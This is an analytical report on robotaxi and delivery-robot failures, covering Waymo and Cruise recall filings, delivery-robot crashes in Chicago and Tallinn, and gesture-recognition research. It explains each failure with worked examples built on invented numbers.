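| 10 mph | 2.77 m | Hits the robot at 4 mph |
| 9 mph | 2.36 m | Stops 18 cm short |
| 8 mph | 1.99 m | Stops 55 cm short |

The public does not know the Waymo's actual speed in the turn, or how far away it was when the robot moved. But the table shows why "wrong class" and "too little time" are compatible explanations. A car that expects an object to move approaches it more slowly, so it has more time to react when the object moves. If a pedestrian had been standing where the robot was, the Waymo would probably have slowed or waited before a move like the robot's last one became a problem.

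On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica had too little time to avoid a child who ran out from behind a tall SUV near a primary school. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) also gives Waymo's estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The car takes the most care around children and still hit this one, so correct classification does not guarantee that it will avoid a collision.

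Still, the SUV in Santa Monica hid the child until the last moment, whereas the robot was already on the crosswalk when the Waymo began its turn. Neither company has mentioned anything that blocked the car's view of the robot. Driving slightly slower might have prevented contact even in Santa Monica. Braking at 7 m/s², a car takes 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and a car travelling at just under 16 mph could have stopped in that distance. NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, all reasons to drive more slowly before any child appears.

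The West Hollywood crash looks most like a prediction failure, in which the software detected the robot but underestimated the chance that it would start moving again. It would be a priority failure if the software estimated that chance correctly and accepted the risk of a minor collision. The hard braking shows that the car was not treating the robot as harmless debris after the robot moved.

### Four objects that led to recalls

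The four recall filings cover these collisions, none of which is known to have injured anyone:

| Object | Company and filing date | Vehicles | Collisions | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus | Cruise, April 2023 | 300 | 1 | Prediction |
| Pickup towed backwards | Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | 2 | Prediction |
| Utility pole | Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | 1 | Recognition |
| Chains and gates | Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 | Recognition in some, probably priority or prediction in others |

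The bus crash happened in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car at first detected both halves of an articulated bus as it pulled out from a stop. Once the bus was in the car's lane, its rear half hid its front half. The bus then slowed. The software predicted that the hidden front half was still moving forward and would pull the rear along, so the car braked too late and hit the back of the bus.

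Suppose, to use invented figures, that the bus was travelling at 20 km/h and slowed at 2 m/s². The software would have predicted that the bus would travel 11 metres in two seconds, but it would have travelled only 7, leaving the gap four metres shorter than planned. The car's sensors had a clear view of the slowing rear half throughout, but the software gave more weight to its stored information about the front.

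This is nearly the reverse of the Austin crash in May 2026, in which a Waymo apparently discarded a police officer's instruction as soon as traffic hid him. The Cruise car kept using old information for too long, even though live evidence contradicted it. Making the software remember every object for longer would help with the officer but might make the bus problem worse. Cruise had introduced the faulty part of the software ten weeks before the bus crash, and it replaced the software two days afterwards.

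Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two of the company's vehicles hitting the same towed pickup in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. The tow truck was driving straight along a shared centre turn lane. The pickup behind it faced backwards, and the wheels on its rearmost axle were turned, so it stuck out at a constant angle into the next lane. A Waymo coming up behind in that lane clipped it. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the pickup.

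Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes a wrong prediction of the pickup's movement to a "persistent orientation mismatch" but does not say what the prediction was. A plausible guess is that the software predicted the pickup would swing back into line behind the tow truck, as an ordinary trailer does after a turn, and leave the lane clear. If so, a much simpler rule, that an object will keep moving as it has for the past few seconds, would have been more accurate.

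Waymo called this towing configuration exceptionally rare, and any one car was no doubt unlikely to meet it. But every car in the fleet ran the same software, so each Waymo that came up behind the same oddly towed pickup was liable to make the same mistake. If one human driver misjudges such a pickup, the next will probably notice the problem.

The pole had nothing unusual about it except its position. On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo was on its way to a passenger through a Phoenix alley with wooden utility poles on both sides. The poles stood level with the road, with no kerb to separate them from it, and the car hit one at 8 mph as it pulled over, as Wessling (2024), in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*, recounts. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a crash:

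- the pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface;
- the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score";
- the pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover;
- nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

The damage score appears to be an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. Such scores are useful because a car should drive over a plastic bag without braking hard for it. A low score for a utility pole means that the software detected an object but failed to recognize what it was, and a gap in the map left the car without a backup. Waymo corrected both the software and the map within about two weeks.

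A blog post on the recall, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), asks how such a score could have survived peer review, simulation and road tests. It suggests that the car could probably drive down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the error appeared only when it pulled over into an area that the map treated as safe. The four conditions support this explanation. If each held independently in one situation out of a hundred, all four would coincide once in a hundred million. However, they are unlikely to be independent in alleys. A test team could also have found the bad score without a crash by checking the scores the software gave to ordinary poles.

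Chains and gates proved harder to fix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions either to how the system detected the barrier or to how it responded after detection, but doesn't give the number for each cause. A thin chain could plausibly go undetected. If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart, the gap between neighbouring beams is about 5 cm at 30 metres, so a taut chain 2 cm thick can fit between them. The gap shrinks to 2 cm only at about 11 metres, but a car travelling at 25 mph needs about 12 metres to react and stop. Cameras can detect the chain instead, provided that the software has been trained to distinguish a thin dark line from the road behind it. A gate is large enough to detect easily, so the car's response to it is a more likely cause. The software might, for example, have predicted that the gate would open.

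NHTSA cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more between February and December 2024. Waymo said it had already identified the problem and was working on it when the inquiry began in May 2024. It released its main fix that November, almost two years after the first cited collision, and the fix reached the whole fleet by 26 December. The last known collision happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and Waymo did not state which version the car was running. Waymo said the fix significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions, a more cautious claim than Cruise's assurance that its bus problem would not recur. The inquiry also covered apparent traffic violations, and *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* reports that NHTSA counted 109 crash reports before closing it without further action.

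Other incidents have been harder to classify. Late in 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco killed KitKat, a well-known shop cat. The Los Angeles Times describes video in which the cat stays under the stationary car for several seconds while a woman crouches beside the car and tries to coax the cat out. This was a memory failure if the sensors had detected the cat going under the car, and a recognition failure if they had not. Either way, most human drivers would have waited on seeing a stranger crouching by the wheel. In December 2025, a hand truck fell from the open back of a lorry in Brisbane, California, and collided with the Waymo behind it, according to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. An open trailer door is a good reason to keep more distance, even though no car can predict exactly when a load will fall.

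### Mistakes by the robots

Two delivery robots broke bus shelters in Chicago within three days in March 2026. About 100 robots were operating in the city, all from Serve or its competitor Coco Robotics.

On 22 March a Serve robot drove through a glass panel. Ali Kashani, the company's chief executive, said that its robots have three internal sensors and several cameras so that one can detect what another misses, but that all three sensors had failed at once. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), a news article republished by a University of Pennsylvania robotics laboratory, gives a likely reason. Winter dirt and snow make a shelter's glass easier to detect, but rain washes them off. Three sensors that each miss an obstacle once in a hundred times, for unrelated reasons, will all miss it once in a million. But clean glass can defeat several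 optical sensors for the same reason, so adding a third helps little. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student at the laboratory, is working on an ultrasonic sensor because sound does not pass through glass.

The Coco crash on 24 March was partly a human error. Carl Hansen, a Coco vice president, said that dull light had made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator had chosen to steer around a post by going through the shelter. An operator who relies on the robot's sensors can't see what they miss, so human control is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. Coco told its operators never to drive through shelters, and Serve made its robots slow down near them. Neither change makes glass easier to detect elsewhere, such as at a shop front.

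Both companies presented the crashes as rare. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* reports that the companies' robots had logged nearly 30,000 miles on Chicago pavements the year before, with only a handful of safety incidents. The incident count depends heavily on the companies' own reports. One man said he tripped over a Serve robot and needed stitches. Serve said he walked away with no visible marks, but it later processed a claim for him.

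The most harmful recent case happened in Tallinn, Estonia, on 26 October 2026. A Bolt delivery robot, made by Starship Technologies, entered a crossing on a red light in front of a city bus. The driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine of them were injured, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. The bus also hit the robot and pushed it along the road.

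Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's chief operating officer, blamed a misread signal. He said that it was dark, that a lit billboard stood behind the traffic lights, and that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports that he also said the robot's light sensor had not worked properly, and that the absence of approaching vehicles may have influenced its decision to cross. If both explanations are right, the robot failed to recognise the signal and then failed to detect or anticipate the bus. Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026) reports that Starship also pointed out that its robots had crossed that junction successfully more than 4,000 times, but few of those crossings may have involved the same darkness, billboard and approaching bus.

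The Tallinn crash is also a reason to doubt the low penalty that a planner might assign to hitting a robot. All the injuries came from the attempt to avoid it. When an ambulance carrying a patient collided with a Coco robot in Hollywood in January 2026, nobody was injured, but a second ambulance had to finish the journey, according to CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported* (2026).

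Delivery robots also stop or go where they should not. ZDNet Korea's *배송 로봇, 도심 한복판서 ‘충돌’…반복 사고에 안전성 논란* describes a Coco robot that stopped on a railway track in Miami in January 2026 and stayed there until a train hit it, and a Serve robot that crossed a police line at a shooting scene in 2022. A freight train reportedly ran over a stranded Starship robot in Oregon in 2022, according to a related entry in the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Allegedly Collides With Serve Robotics Delivery Bot in Los Angeles*. Robotaxi developers therefore can't assume that a delivery robot will obey signals or finish crossing.

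### When both parties are machines

The car and the robot in West Hollywood could not signal to each other the way a pedestrian who stops halfway across a street can wave a driver on. The headlights on Serve's robots resemble eyes but give a car no useful information about where the robot will go next, and neither company has described any direct communication between the two machines. Each machine had to predict the other's path from its movement, and the robot's last movement before it set off was backwards.

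A self-driving car and a delivery robot can block each other even when both are cautious. If each is programmed to stop, wait two seconds and go unless the other has moved, they will repeatedly set off together and stop. Random waiting times would break the deadlock, as they do in some computer networks, and so would an agreed rule that the robot always goes first. A radio message would be better still, but companies would have to agree on a format and decide how far to trust one another's messages.

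Remote staff could not have done much in the final second. If video from the robot took 0.2 seconds to reach Serve's supervisor, who then needed a second to react, a robot moving at 1.3 metres per second would have travelled about 1.6 metres before it responded. In the braking example above, the episode lasted under 0.7 seconds. The supervisor's useful decision came earlier, when the robot was paused and the Waymo was about to turn. A Waymo notifies the company's remote response team after a collision, but TechCrunch could not establish whether that team knew of this one or whether either machine needed human help to get free. Two remote teams may have watched the same minute-long standoff with no established way to talk to each other. The companies confirmed that they later spoke about how to avoid a repeat.

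They gave TechCrunch no clear answer on who would pay if a future collision did more damage. The answer is easier when only one machine is involved than when two may both have contributed. In Chicago, the city held Serve and Coco responsible for the cost of the broken bus shelters, and Coco told reporters that it took full responsibility for its share, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. A transport official in Denver told Westword that Waymo would be liable for a crash that its car caused.

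In West Hollywood, Waymo could point to the red hand and the robot's sudden restart. Serve could reply that a car has to avoid an obstacle it has already detected, whatever the signal. A court might also have to separate the remote supervisor's choices from the robot's software. California courts generally divide damages by each side's share of the fault, so a company 70% to blame for $5,000 of damage to its own robot could recover $1,500. Each company would hold its own logs and video, and both have good reason to settle such small claims privately, which leaves no precedent for a serious case. Injured third parties, such as the bus passengers in Tallinn, could not settle so easily. The facts there are still disputed. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, the transport company accused the robot of leaving the scene, while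 Starship's data showed that it had stayed beside the road for several minutes.

Serve said that the West Hollywood crash was the first between one of its robots and a robotaxi. Keyword searches of news coverage and SGO crash narratives turn up no later collision between a delivery robot and a robotaxi, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. IIHS, a road safety institute funded by American insurers, notes that the reporting order covers crashes that cause, or may cause, death, injury or property damage, so a bump that left both machines unharmed may never appear in the data. Searches also depend on the words each operator chose for its narrative, because the form has no category for delivery robots. The entry for the 2024 crash lists what the Waymo hit as "Other, see Narrative".

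## Recall filings on closed lanes, school buses and flooded roads

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo recalled its software once over school buses, once over flooded roads and twice over closed freeway lanes. Each time it had to tell NHTSA in a Part 573 report what its cars had done wrong.

### Why cars drove away from stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the driver's side. They have to wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025 some Waymos slowed or stopped for a bus, then drove on while the arm was still out.

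Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it had designed its system to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include city buses and school buses. This is sensible when a robotaxi is blocking a city bus in a narrow street. The feature was not new, but Waymo linked it to no problems with school buses before a software release dated 20 August 2025, which went out widely in mid-September. The release changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes judged that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path.

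The system made a prediction error by misjudging what the bus driver was trying to do. The error mattered only because the system also had its priorities wrong, ranking clearing the way above staying stopped. Waymo's stated fix addresses the priorities. The new software no longer ranks moving out of a vehicle's way above staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The update also included other changes to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

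The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. Police did not cite Waymo for it, but Waymo linked 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to the same behaviour. The last citation came during the rollout of the fix, which ran from 5 to 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 cars, and Waymo knew of no collisions.

### How a new prediction can flip an old decision

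A small example with invented costs shows how a change to the predictions alone could make a car break a rule that nobody had touched. Suppose the planner charges 2 for blocking a bus and 1 for passing it while its arm is out. If p is the car's estimate of the chance that it is blocking the bus, then

expected cost of staying = 2p
cost of passing = 1

and the car goes as soon as p rises above 50%.

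| Estimated chance of blocking the bus | Cost of staying | Cost of passing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6 | 1 | Stay |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1 | Go |
| 95% | 1.9 | 1 | Go |

If the old software usually estimated 30% and the new software estimates 60%, the car switches from waiting to passing, even though both penalties are unchanged.

The new predictor could lead to more illegal passes even if it were more accurate than the old one. Suppose a bus driver wants the robotaxi to move so that she can pull out once the children are across. The old predictor might put the chance that she wants this at 30% and the new one at 95%. The new estimate is closer to the truth, but it makes the car pass the bus. Engineers who tested the predictor on its own could find that it had improved on every measure and release the car without noticing the problem. They would catch it only by testing the whole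 system with stopped school buses.

A longer wait also makes an error more likely, because the planner repeats its calculation many times while the bus is loading. If the estimate has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold in any given second, independently of the others, the chance that it crosses at least once in 30 seconds is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, so a car that stops correctly nearly every time would still often leave too soon.

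Raising the penalty for passing to 10 would keep the car from passing a single bus, since the penalty for blocking one bus is never more than 2. But if the planner adds up the penalties for every priority vehicle it estimates the car is blocking, six vehicles at 2 each would total 12, and the car would pass again. A fixed ranking avoids this by having the planner discard every path that passes a bus with its arm out before it compares the penalties of the remaining paths. The car then stays put whatever the planner predicts the bus will do. Waymo's description of its repair fits either method.

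A ranking also has drawbacks. The car would wait indefinitely behind a bus with a jammed stop arm, or delay an ambulance, unless its designers had written in an exception or a remote human could step in. The rule also applies only if the system detects the arm, so the car can still drive past the bus when detection fails.

### Whether the school-bus fix held

The Austin school district soon doubted the repair. In a November 2025 letter, it listed 19 illegal passes by Waymos, at least five of them after the company had told the district about a software fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In one case, the car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Some of these later passes may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. The district's total is higher than Waymo's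 12 citations partly because Waymo included only citations it had traced to this one behaviour.

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses in 2026. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that in March the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, said it was looking into a January incident. In November NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering nearly 3,000 cars. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

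The violations after the fix look more damning than they should, because that period is much longer than the one before it. Suppose 60% of the violations came after the fix. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and roughly nine months of school had passed between the fix and NHTSA's query. The monthly share of violations would then have fallen from 20% to under 7%, while the fleet was growing. The update may therefore have prevented many violations, but it clearly did not stop cars from passing school buses, which a parent would have expected a "remedy" to do.

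The later violations may also have had other causes. The incident that prompted NHTSA's first investigation, in October 2025, looks different from the behaviour that Waymo described. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it close to children getting off, and turned left around it. The stop arm was on the far side of the bus, which would have blocked the car's view of the arm for much of the approach. A new rule about staying stopped for a stop arm would not help much if the car failed to register the arm.

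### Closed ramps in Phoenix, coned lanes in California

Waymo opened its freeway service to riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Entering a work zone by mistake is more dangerous on a freeway, where only a row of cones may separate workers from traffic at 65 mph, than on a city street, where a driver is usually going slowly enough to stop.

One Waymo drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Road crews had planned all these closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved what it calls "operational mitigations", which included better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found the causes.

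Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when it sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Slade recalls merging lanes, cars "all over the place", construction signs and flashing lights. The robotaxi eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. Slade's ride may have been one of the seven, but neither he nor Waymo has publicly confirmed that.

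In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars, Waymo said its system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both. Waymo cited only the failure to recognise signs in the Phoenix cases, and cited both causes in the Bay Area without saying how many of the seven cars each one affected.

There may be no clean way to separate failures of recognition from failures of priority. A closed lane is usually empty, so a planner that is avoiding other cars will favor it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the open lane is full of merging traffic and carries a 1% chance of a collision with a penalty of 100, for an expected penalty of 1. The penalty for entering a closed lane is 5, but the planner estimates only a 10% chance that this lane is closed. The expected penalty for moving over is 0.1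 × 5 = 0.5, so the car drives between the cones. Better recognition would have kept it out, since an estimate of 30% raises the expected penalty to 1.5, but so would a closed-lane penalty of 20, which raises it to 2. An engineer could therefore fairly attribute the entry to either recognition or priority.

The June update worked on both by improving recognition of freeway construction zones and giving them more weight against other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. In the example, a car with better recognition would stay out of the closed lane in the original traffic. But if the merging became chaotic enough to triple the risk in the open lane, the penalty for staying there would rise to 3, and the car would again choose the closed lane at 1.5. A repair that only shifts the balance can therefore pass many tests and still fail in worse traffic.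 Waymo has not disclosed whether its repair works this way.

Waymo began to install the update on 16 June and finished on 29 June. It told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, though some reports put the return in July. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, writes only that service resumed later in the year. The July date may come from a gradual return, or from the amended recall report, which Waymo submitted on 2 July.

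### Eleven more entries

By the autumn Waymo had added freeway service in Miami and Austin, and its cars were entering closed lanes again. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese account of the new recall filing, reports that between 1 October and 6 November eight cars failed to recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Waymo changed its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November.

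Three Waymos entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, probably on 5 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, in The Straits Times, attributes that date to Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Waymo's recall filing dates three such entries to 9 November. These were most likely two separate events, though press reports can make them look like one. Rivers reports both, and the Burlingame entries fit among the eight that Waymo counted up to 6 November. Press accounts of the filing don't place the 9 November entries on Route 101.

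If Waymo's eight entries include the Burlingame cars, 18 of the year's 24 known entries happened on four days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. Like the two Waymos that hit the same towed pickup, these cars were probably repeating one another's mistakes, so the 24 entries represent far fewer separate mistakes. An operator who noticed the first entry quickly enough could have prevented some of the later ones.

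Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the June update reduced the rate of entries. Waymo's cars made 13 known entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But freeway driving stopped or shrank during part of the spring, and the service covered more cities by autumn. Waymo has not published how many freeway closures its cars met in either period. Its count includes no entries from July to September, perhaps because none happened or perhaps because the count begins on 1 October. The update did not solve the problem, as Waymo acknowledged by filing a second recall.

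### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November, the day after the Burlingame entries, California Highway Patrol officers ran a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 in San Francisco, slowing traffic so they could clear debris. A Waymo tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder, Rivers writes, before police blocked that way too. A video from another vehicle shows an officer steering his patrol car into the Waymo's path. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, the patrol told NBC Bay Area that several officers had used their cars to stop the Waymo and that it eventually stayed back with the other traffic.

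In a traffic break, a police car with flashing lights swings slowly from side to side, and drivers understand that they should stay behind it. There are no cones or signs, and no map shows a closed lane. The video is consistent with three kinds of failure. The software may have treated the patrol car as an ordinary slow vehicle and tried to pass through the gap that kept opening on one side, which would be a recognition failure. It may have identified a police operation but still given priority to making progress, which would be a priority failure. Or it may have expected the patrol car to stay in one lane, which would be a prediction failure.

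The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so officers clearing debris from an open freeway may never have triggered the improvement. Waymo's list of lanes closed by patrol cars suggests that it counted this incident among its eight incidents, but press accounts of the filing do not confirm that.

### California's ban and the second freeway recall

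On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar driverless operation and testing on all California freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones containing workers, vehicles and equipment. The order became public on 17 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department cited the Burlingame entries and the traffic break, and noted that both came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar incidents in May.

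The ban does not affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets. California revised its rules for driverless cars in April 2026, giving the DMV more room to impose partial restrictions of this kind, such as limits on where or in what conditions a company's cars may drive. In 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits entirely. Since July, a related state law has let police send a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule, because there is no driver to ticket.

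To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The department has set no timetable. Waymo is still allowed to test on the state's freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, so it can gather some of that evidence.

Waymo also stopped its driverless freeway service in every other market. On 19 November, the day it filed its recall over police hand signals, it also filed recall 26E086 for the same 4,488 cars. The June freeway recall had covered only the fifth-generation system, so the sixth evidently has the problem too. By 11 November, Waymo had applied an interim remedy to all the cars by keeping them off freeways. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

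Waymo replied that none of the closed-lane events had caused a collision or an injury, and called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. No source contradicts the claim about collisions, but 11 entries are too few to show that driving in a closed lane is fairly safe. If each entry independently had a one-in-ten chance of a crash, there would still be no crashes in 11 entries about 31% of the time. The clusters weaken the evidence further, because three cars passing the same empty stretch of roadworks on the same night provide little more evidence than one. "Isolated" is also hard to defend, because 13 similar entries had led to a recall five months earlier.

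### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars, Waymo says the defect is that on faster roads, a car may slow but not stop for a flooded lane it has detected.

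Slowing down is normally a good response to uncertainty because it gives the car more time to assess what is ahead. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road needs about 49 metres to stop from 40 mph, but only about 14 metres from 20 mph. The slower car can therefore get much closer to the water before it has to decide whether to enter. But the extra time helps only if the car does decide at the edge, because although it can drive slowly through shallow water, it can still lose its grip or float in deep water.

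This looks like a failure to prioritize correctly, since the car detected the danger and continued anyway. However, water depth is hard to judge from a sensor above the surface, and the word "potentially" in Waymo's description leaves unclear how deep the system estimated the water to be. Stopping for every large puddle on a 40 mph road would endanger the drivers behind, so the designers had a reason to prefer slowing.

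On 20 April, the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and changes to its maps. It had no permanent repair when it filed the recall, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing one. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. So the April restrictions had not kept every car out of floodwater, though they were aimed at faster roads and the streets in May may have been slower ones.

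### From field monitoring to a recall

Waymo's filings also describe how the company handles such problems internally. Its field monitoring picks up unusual events on the road, and engineers look for a cause. A Field Safety Committee can then restrict where the cars drive or order a software change outside the normal release schedule. A separate Safety Board decides whether to declare a recall.

| | School buses | Freeway work zones (June recall) | Flooded roads |
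|---|---|---|---|
| First event in the filing | 22 September 2025 | 11 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 |
| First recorded action | 30 October: committee orders a software fix | 20 April: committee begins its reviews | 20 April: Waymo limits where cars drive |
| Safety Board decides on a recall | 2 December 2025 | 8 June 2026 | 24 April 2026 |
| Days from first event to that decision | 71 | 58 | 4 |

The flood recall was the quickest, perhaps because one event made the danger clear and Waymo could restrict the cars without first finding a software fix. In Phoenix, the committee began meeting nine days after the first car entered a closed freeway, and by then five more had done so. For the school buses, every car had the software fix two weeks before the board decided on a recall. The board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, though human drivers don't all make the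 same mistake, as the cars in a fleet do.

In June the Safety Board asked for more information about how the cars behaved around construction zones before deciding on the recall a week later. This shows that the board does not automatically approve what it receives. The filings do not include its members' names or its risk standard, so outsiders can't tell how often it reviews a problem and decides against a recall.

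### A stated cause and an independent one

A company that files a Part 573 report commits to an explanation on the record. Without Waymo's filing, an outsider who saw a car drive away from a stopped school bus might have guessed that it had failed to detect the stop arm, but probably not that it drove off to help the bus. The details can also count against the company. Waymo disclosed that its August release had triggered the behaviour and that its November restriction had failed within three days.

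The company writes the explanation in a recall filing, and NHTSA doesn't test it before publication. When it acknowledged the June freeway recall, NHTSA (2026) summarised Waymo's account and asked the company to check the summary against its records. The form has a field for describing the cause, but Waymo left it blank in the school-bus, flood and June freeway reports. The public has only a sentence or two about causes, under other headings. For example, Waymo's phrase "other freeway hazards" could mean merging cars, debris or a stopped lorry, and each would point to a different weakness in the planner.

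NHTSA can demand much more when it investigates. On 3 December 2025, the day after the Safety Board chose to recall, NHTSA sent Waymo a letter about school buses. It requested video of each incident, from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after, and renderings of the car's planned paths and the movements it predicted for others. An investigator could use these to check whether the software really had predicted that the bus would move and determined that the car was in the way. NHTSA also requested video of any remote assistance and the criteria by which a car or a remote human may decide to pass a stopped bus. This material could show whether a person had told the car to go, in which case it would be wrong to blame a flaw in the prediction software.

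All of this material comes from Waymo's own systems, although the company risks fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it does not answer promptly and fully. The letter also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a number missing from the recall report. That number is needed to judge the cars' safety, because twelve citations in 1,000 encounters would indicate a far more dangerous car than twelve in a million.

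## Controlled tests of gestures, unfamiliar objects and rare scenes

In a controlled test, researchers decide how many gestures or odd objects the system encounters, so they know the number of encounters as well as the number of failures. But they usually have to test research software, which means their results apply only indirectly to the robotaxis on the street.

### How software reads a gesture

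A typical gesture recogniser works in three steps. A pose-estimation network locates a person's joints in each video frame and records each position as a keypoint. The software then corrects the keypoints for the person's distance from the camera and place in the picture. Finally, a classifier assigns the sequence of corrected keypoints to a class such as "stop" or "go".

Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026), in *Gesture Matters*, built a simple recogniser of this kind. Their pose estimator returns 17 keypoints per frame, including the eyes, shoulders, wrists and hips. The correction is

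corrected position = (position − midpoint of the hips) / torso size

where torso size is the average of the four distances between a shoulder and a hip. Say a pedestrian's wrist is 100 pixels to the side of her hips and 300 pixels above them, and her torso measures 200 pixels. Her hand is then half a torso to the side and one and a half torsos up, about level with her head. If she stood twice as far away, all these distances would halve in the picture and the corrected position would stay the same.

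The software condenses each clip into 76 numbers. Most give the average and maximum positions of the keypoints, and five describe how the hands move. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, uses these numbers to classify the clip. It got 83% of clips right from positions alone, 67% from movement alone and 87% from both. Movement helps because a raised hand can mean "stop" or "hello", and people who say hello often wave.

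More elaborate recognisers use a neural network that processes the keypoints frame by frame and updates its classification as the gesture unfolds. But whatever software is used, a 17-point skeleton includes wrists but no fingers, so a flat palm looks much like a fist. The skeleton also doesn't show whether the person is wearing a uniform or holding a paddle.

### Three tests with actors, pedestrians and police

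*Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues, 2020) introduced what was, to the researchers' knowledge, the first public dataset of traffic-control gestures. Five people in motion-capture suits directed imaginary traffic, without whistles or paddles, at junctions marked out with coloured discs. The researchers labelled every moment of the 250 recordings as "stop", "go", "clear" (leave the junction) or "inactive". The inactive moments included actors looking at a watch or rubbing their hands.

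The researchers trained eight kinds of neural network on data from four of the actors, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this for each actor. The best network reached 87% accuracy. They then tested the networks on five video sequences of a person directing traffic at a real T-junction. The best result was 78%, and one network fell from 83% to 49%. In the street, the software had to estimate the positions of the person's joints from video, and its errors led to mistakes in classifying the gestures.

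| | Wiederer and colleagues, 2020 | Mahdi and colleagues, 2026 | Li and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Five actors in suits | Pedestrians outdoors | Chinese traffic officers |
| Data | 250 recordings | 180 short clips | 134,424 video frames |
| Classes | Stop, go, clear, inactive | Stop, go, thank or greet, none | Eight police gestures, inactive |
| How test data differ from training data | A different actor | Not stated | Different videos, in a fixed official split |
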